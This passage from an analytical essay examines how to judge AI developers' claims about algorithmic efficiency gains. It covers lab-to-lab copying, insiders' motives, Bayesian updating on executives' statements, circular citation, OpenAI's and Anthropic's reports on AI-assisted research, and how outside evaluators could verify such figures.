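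But competitors can copy an invention without a published description. Researchers talk to one another and change employers, and a successful release shows that the idea works. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, some using several times less training compute. Ho has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic built one in about two weeks, though OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with only a rough idea of its design.

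Copying still takes work, because a follower must find out which techniques matter and then train a new model while the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they can't take everything they need from others. Leaders also learn from followers, especially those that publish their methods.

If the leading companies improve 10x a year and followers always copy them six months later, the leaders stay 3.2x ahead and both groups improve at the same rate. For the lead to keep growing, copying must take longer and longer. Secrecy could have that effect, but employees' frequent moves between companies make copying easier.

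Staff who move between closed companies may spread a method among the leaders without making it public. The leading companies would then have similar models and a shared lead over everyone else. The scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* are consistent with the leading companies having similar models. The ten best models, which included some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 points of one another on a scale where the frontier rose 0.55 points a year. That spread equals about four months of progress, so it is unlikely that one company's released models were far ahead of its rivals'.

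A lead could grow faster if AI systems take over more of the research, because frontier companies can run more copies of the best models and use them before anyone else. In April 2026, Ho thought this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

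## How far to trust an insider's number

A developer's staff can see whether the lead of their private methods over published ones is growing, because they can run both on the same chips. Outsiders mostly can't check this, so how far they can trust an insider's figure depends on what the speaker could know and whether the speaker would have given the same figure if it were wrong.

### What insiders can see

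Outsiders know little more about software efficiency than its average growth rate. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that they therefore had to assume a constant pace, although they thought reasoning models might have sped progress up. A developer that repeated the same small training runs every quarter could measure whether the pace had changed. It also knows how much compute each of its models took and how many of its ideas failed, and it has the compute to test which improvements still work at full size. Ho and Whitfill point out that an outsider would need enough compute for a frontier training run to test this.

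Amodei's essay on DeepSeek includes some statements that only an insider could make. He wrote that, contrary to some rumours, no larger or more expensive model played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that is right, the comparison between Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 doesn't leave out the compute of a larger teacher model. But only Anthropic's staff can confirm his statement. Amodei also twice declined to give Sonnet's exact cost, the number readers would most need to check his argument.

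Amodei offered his figure of 4x a year as a guess, and it makes less use of what he knows. Even so, Byrnes, who suspects the figure involves double counting, admits in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that he feels "weird about lecturing Dario Amodei", who knows far more about training language models than he does. Amodei's expertise gives his figure some weight, because someone who sees internal results every week would probably notice if the true rate were 1.2x or 50x. But it is much harder to tell 3x from 5x by impression, and his figure differs from the public ones within that range.

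Insiders also make ordinary mistakes. Amodei had said in interviews that DeepSeek owned 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but in a footnote to the essay he corrected this to a mix of three related chips. A figure in a footnoted essay therefore deserves somewhat more trust than one given in an interview or on a conference stage, where Altman gave several of his largest figures.

### Motives for high and low figures

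Fast progress is good news for a company that wants to raise money, sell subscriptions or hire researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI policy institute GovAI, says that leading companies may publish their efficiency gains to advertise their products or attract talent, and that companies that have fallen behind may hesitate to show where they stand. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark is consistent with both predictions. The company gave a figure for its gain over its previous model, but none in the text for its advantage over rivals.

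Developers also have reasons to report low figures or none at all. A developer that reports a tenfold saving lets its competitors know that such a saving can be found. Rapid efficiency gains also strengthen the case for lowering the compute thresholds in regulation, which a developer may want to avoid, though one that favours strict rules has an incentive to report high figures. Chan and colleagues add that evidence of AI systems outperforming people at AI research could alarm the public about unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

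A high normal rate of progress suited Amodei's argument when he wrote his essay. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he was defending American controls on chip exports to China, which many people thought DeepSeek's success had discredited. If training costs normally fall 4x a year, a cheap Chinese model is not a breakthrough. He later told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that people had been "way overreacting".

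How much he needed the 4x depends on a cost he did not disclose. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, so that DeepSeek's $6 million was a fivefold saving. Amodei allows a full year of progress and a twofold gap in quality. The normal trend then has to account for only

5 / 2 = 2.5x a year

Amodei's conclusion is plausible on Ho and colleagues' public estimate of 2.8x, so he had no need to exaggerate, but his higher figure of 4x makes it considerably safer. If Sonnet cost $40 million, the trend has to account for 3.3x, which only the 4x figure covers. His own dates suggest a shorter gap between the models, which would also raise the requirement.

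A high rate of algorithmic progress also complicates Amodei's case for export controls. If the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold every year, a country with few chips will soon be able to match today's models. Amodei answers that companies spend their savings on training smarter models, so the country with more chips stays ahead. Someone choosing a number only to support export controls might have preferred a lower rate, which would have made chips look harder to replace.

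Motive can also affect what a speaker leaves out, so an essay can favour one side even if every sentence in it is true. Amodei called R1 much less interesting than V3 as an innovation and did not mention R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained to reason without first showing it worked examples. An online commenter in the discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* noted that the ARC Prize team considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1, and asked whether Amodei was "deliberately underemphasizing" it or whether the large laboratories already knew the method. Either explanation is possible.

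None of this is evidence that the 4x figure is false, since people with something to gain from a statement often make it because it is true. Epoch AI does not compete with DeepSeek, and its *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* also treats DeepSeek's model as one example of a long-running trend, which it puts at about 3x a year for pre-training and higher with post-training included. A motive is a reason to give a statement less weight and stay closer to one's earlier opinion, but not to move towards the opposite view.

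### How far a claim should shift an opinion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how this works. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's methods improved at least 4x last year. The developer's chief executive then announces that they did. The reader believes that the executive would say so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The new probability is

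(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

In 100 such cases, the executive would make 45 true announcements and 30 false ones, so 45 out of 75 would be true. The announcement is evidence, but it raises the reader's confidence in the claim only from 50% to 60%. A reader who started at 20%, perhaps because the claim was more surprising, would reach only 27%.

The result depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. The table starts from even odds each time and also gives the probability if the speaker says nothing. All the inputs are invented.

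| Speaker | Claims it if true | Claims it if false | Probability after the claim | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager to promote the company | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| Makes the claim regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| Would be caught if wrong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| Reluctant to admit it | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% | 42% |

An eager promoter's silence is more informative than their claims. They would nearly always announce a real success, so silence suggests there was none. A secretive company's silence is much less informative, because it would probably have said nothing either way.

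The last row describes statements against the speaker's interest. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 essay on AI building itself that its typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. A company that wanted only to impress would have left out that caveat. Altman's doubt that OpenAI could repeat its thousandfold fall in cost deserves extra weight for the same reason.

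A reader can estimate these probabilities by asking what would happen to a speaker who was wrong. Customers can check a price within minutes, but if an internal efficiency rate is wrong by a factor of two, probably nobody outside the company will ever find out.

### Circular support

Two sources that agree are stronger evidence than one, provided they reached their figures separately. Amodei had seen a public estimate before he gave his guess, and he linked to it beside the guess. According to *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis*, it was Epoch AI's 8-month halving time. A year later, Epoch AI's newsletter, written by that estimate's lead author, defended the idea of severalfold yearly gains partly on the ground that the evidence "corroborates Dario Amodei". Someone who reads the three documents in order could take Amodei's number as separate support for the estimate, though it may not be independent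 of it.

The same newsletter cites figures for computer vision from frontier AI companies. If these are Hernandez and Brown's, they are also where Amodei started.

Suppose the original estimate alone makes some proposition about the rate three times as likely, in odds, and an independent insider's agreement would multiply the odds by another 1.5. Starting from even odds:

| What the reader counts | Odds | Probability |
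|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The estimate and the insider, as if independent | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |
| The same two, and a later review that cites the insider | 6.75 to 1 | 87% |

If the insider had only repeated the estimate, the correct answer would be 75% in every row, and the reader would have become more confident without learning anything.

Amodei's link to the estimate is probably a weak endorsement, because he had access to Anthropic's results and would have been unlikely to recommend an estimate that they flatly contradicted. Ho offers the agreement as one consideration among several, including his own comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. Counting the documents as separate measurements would be a mistake. Independent evidence is worth more, and the retraining experiments provide some, because the experimenters counted the FLOP themselves.

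### Six questions to ask about a claim

A reader can learn a good deal about a figure before deciding whether to trust the person who gave it:

1. What became smaller: training FLOP, the dollar cost of training, the price of a token or the cost of a task?
2. What is the comparison? A gain over a company's own weak model may include catching up with others.
3. How long did the gain take?
4. At what scale did anyone measure it? Some gains vanish in larger models, and others grow.
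5. Does the figure include better chips or better data?
6. Can anyone outside the company check it?

The table applies these questions to a strong claim, Andrej Karpathy's figures for his small language model nanochat, and a weak one, xAI's 6x figure for training Grok 4.

| Question | nanochat | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Dollar cost of training, from about $43,000 to $73 | "Compute efficiency" of training |
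| Comparison | GPT-2, on a named set of tests | Not stated |
| Period | Seven years | Not stated |
| Scale | A small model at GPT-2's level | Reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training |
| Hardware and data | Includes both | Unclear |
| Outside check | Anyone can run the code | None |

The nanochat claim is strong even though it does not measure algorithmic progress directly. It is clearly a fall in dollar cost, so nobody needs to mistake it for a fall in FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes the details behind both costs. Karpathy trained nanochat in three hours on a machine with eight H100 chips. He reckoned that OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip-hour:

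32 × 168 × $8 = $43,008

A sceptic can dispute any of these inputs or repeat the cheaper half of the comparison for $73. Because Karpathy published the code, the comparison isn't an insider claim in the sense used here, but it is a useful standard for judging such claims.

xAI's figure may be perfectly accurate. But a reader who fully trusted the company still could not calculate a yearly rate from it, and more confidence in xAI's honesty would not help.

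Meta's claim of more than 10x is the best of the developers' claims. Meta answers most of the questions, but outsiders can't repeat the runs.

Not knowing what period an insider's number covers is a much bigger problem than not knowing whether it includes hardware gains. Removing hardware from a figure of 4x lowers it to about 3x, but a tenfold gain is about 21.5x a year if it took nine months and 3.2x a year if it took two years.

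### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported about their own pace

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, is one of the most detailed accounts of how a developer uses AI in its own research. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025.

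The post gives no efficiency rate, and none of these figures can be used as one. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent achieves anything. The dollar amounts depend on OpenAI's prices, so an 80% price cut like the one it made for GPT-5.6 Luna would cut them to a fifth for the same work. The increase in experiments may reflect better tools, but OpenAI notes that its available compute has also grown significantly.

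OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become bottlenecks. In the previous six months, people had also intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so even these figures depend on the company's own system and on which tasks it could score.

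News reports did not always include the caveats. In the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) described the agents as producing more than three days of "research output" for each human day, although OpenAI had written about effort, not output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the number better, as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents and "not how many researchers those agents can replace". When a news report gives a surprising number, it helps to check the original source to see what was measured.

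OpenAI clearly keeps precise records, since the same post reported that the computing power allocated to one class of models had fallen 59.2% in a week. But its silence about efficiency is weak evidence of slow progress, because developers seldom publish rates of efficiency improvement and OpenAI says it has to balance openness against protecting proprietary information.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model "does not cross our threshold for dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. Under its policy at the time, that threshold was roughly double the normal pace of improvement. That judgment is compatible with the eightfold rise in merged code, because code is only one input to research.

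The two statements also show that one company can have motives both to overstate and to understate progress. A large productivity gain impresses customers, while crossing a danger threshold would call for stricter precautions. Anthropic therefore had reason to prefer the finding that it had not crossed the threshold, though that does not make the finding wrong.

Even if it is right, it leaves a wide range of efficiency rates open. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows 3x and efficiency improves 3x, so effective compute grows 9x. If capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, twice the normal pace means

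9² = 81x a year

With compute still growing 3x, efficiency would have to improve 27x to reach the threshold. Anthropic could truthfully report that it had not crossed the threshold whether efficiency had improved 4x, 10x or 20x.

### What outsiders could verify

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI systems have taken over AI research and the consequences. One is the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, which is the figure the public debate lacks. Ideally, they want separate figures for training and running models.

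They define algorithmic progress as a percentage reduction, which makes large differences look small. A 4x gain is a 75% reduction, a 10x gain is 90%, and a 60x gain is 98%. The factor would be clearer to readers.

Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high. The main cost is that a company might have to train extra models it has no intention of selling. This need not be expensive compared with a frontier run. Suppose a developer trains last year's recipe and this year's at 10²³, 3 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. The six runs take

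2 × (10²³ + 3 × 10²³ + 10²⁴) = 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about 3% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Using three sizes would also show whether the gain grows or shrinks with scale, at least over that range.

The metric would not separate better algorithms from better data, and Chan and colleagues warn that some apparent gains may come from training larger models. It also measures only what it costs a developer to reach a given score. The cost of scoring 50% on a test could fall every year while the best achievable score stayed at 75%.

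Voluntary publication would add another bias. If four developers' efficiency improves 2x, 3x, 4x and 10x in a year, the geometric mean, which is the appropriate average for factors, is 3.9x. If only the fastest two publish, outsiders will calculate 6.3x, even though both published figures are correct. An industry-wide aggregate would avoid this, and companies would find it less sensitive because it would not reveal how each of them compares with the others.

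Chan and colleagues do not include efficiency in the metrics they recommend that companies, governments and other organisations concentrate on first, which they chose because they consider them relatively neglected. For confidential reporting to governments, they suggest measures such as how companies divide their compute and what share of research spending goes on it. These would help less than a measure of efficiency. A reported figure for compute's share of AI companies' research spending would replace Ho and Whitfill's guess of 59% to 75%, but it would not show how fast methods improve.

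Someone would have to examine a company's training runs to verify the rate it reports. That rate could be too high because the company chose a test on which it had improved unusually fast, or because it tuned the new recipe more carefully than the old one.

Embedded evaluators might be able to check an insider's number. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). If these evaluators can only test finished models, they will learn about capability but almost nothing about efficiency. With access to training logs, they could confirm how many FLOP a run used, whether a figure like 4x includes gains from new chips, and how many failed attempts preceded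 each success. They could publish these findings without revealing the company's methods.

The hardest thing to check would be how much compute the old methods would have needed. An evaluator could learn this from logs of past runs only if the developer had trained comparable models with both the old and new methods. Otherwise, the evaluator would need the authority to request new runs, such as the six above, and enough expertise to notice if the company had given the old methods poor settings.

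Evaluators at several companies could determine the rate of algorithmic progress for the whole field, which an evaluator at one company could not, if they agreed on the same tests and the same definition of training compute. They could also report whether the gap between private and published methods was growing, which outsiders can infer only indirectly from released models.
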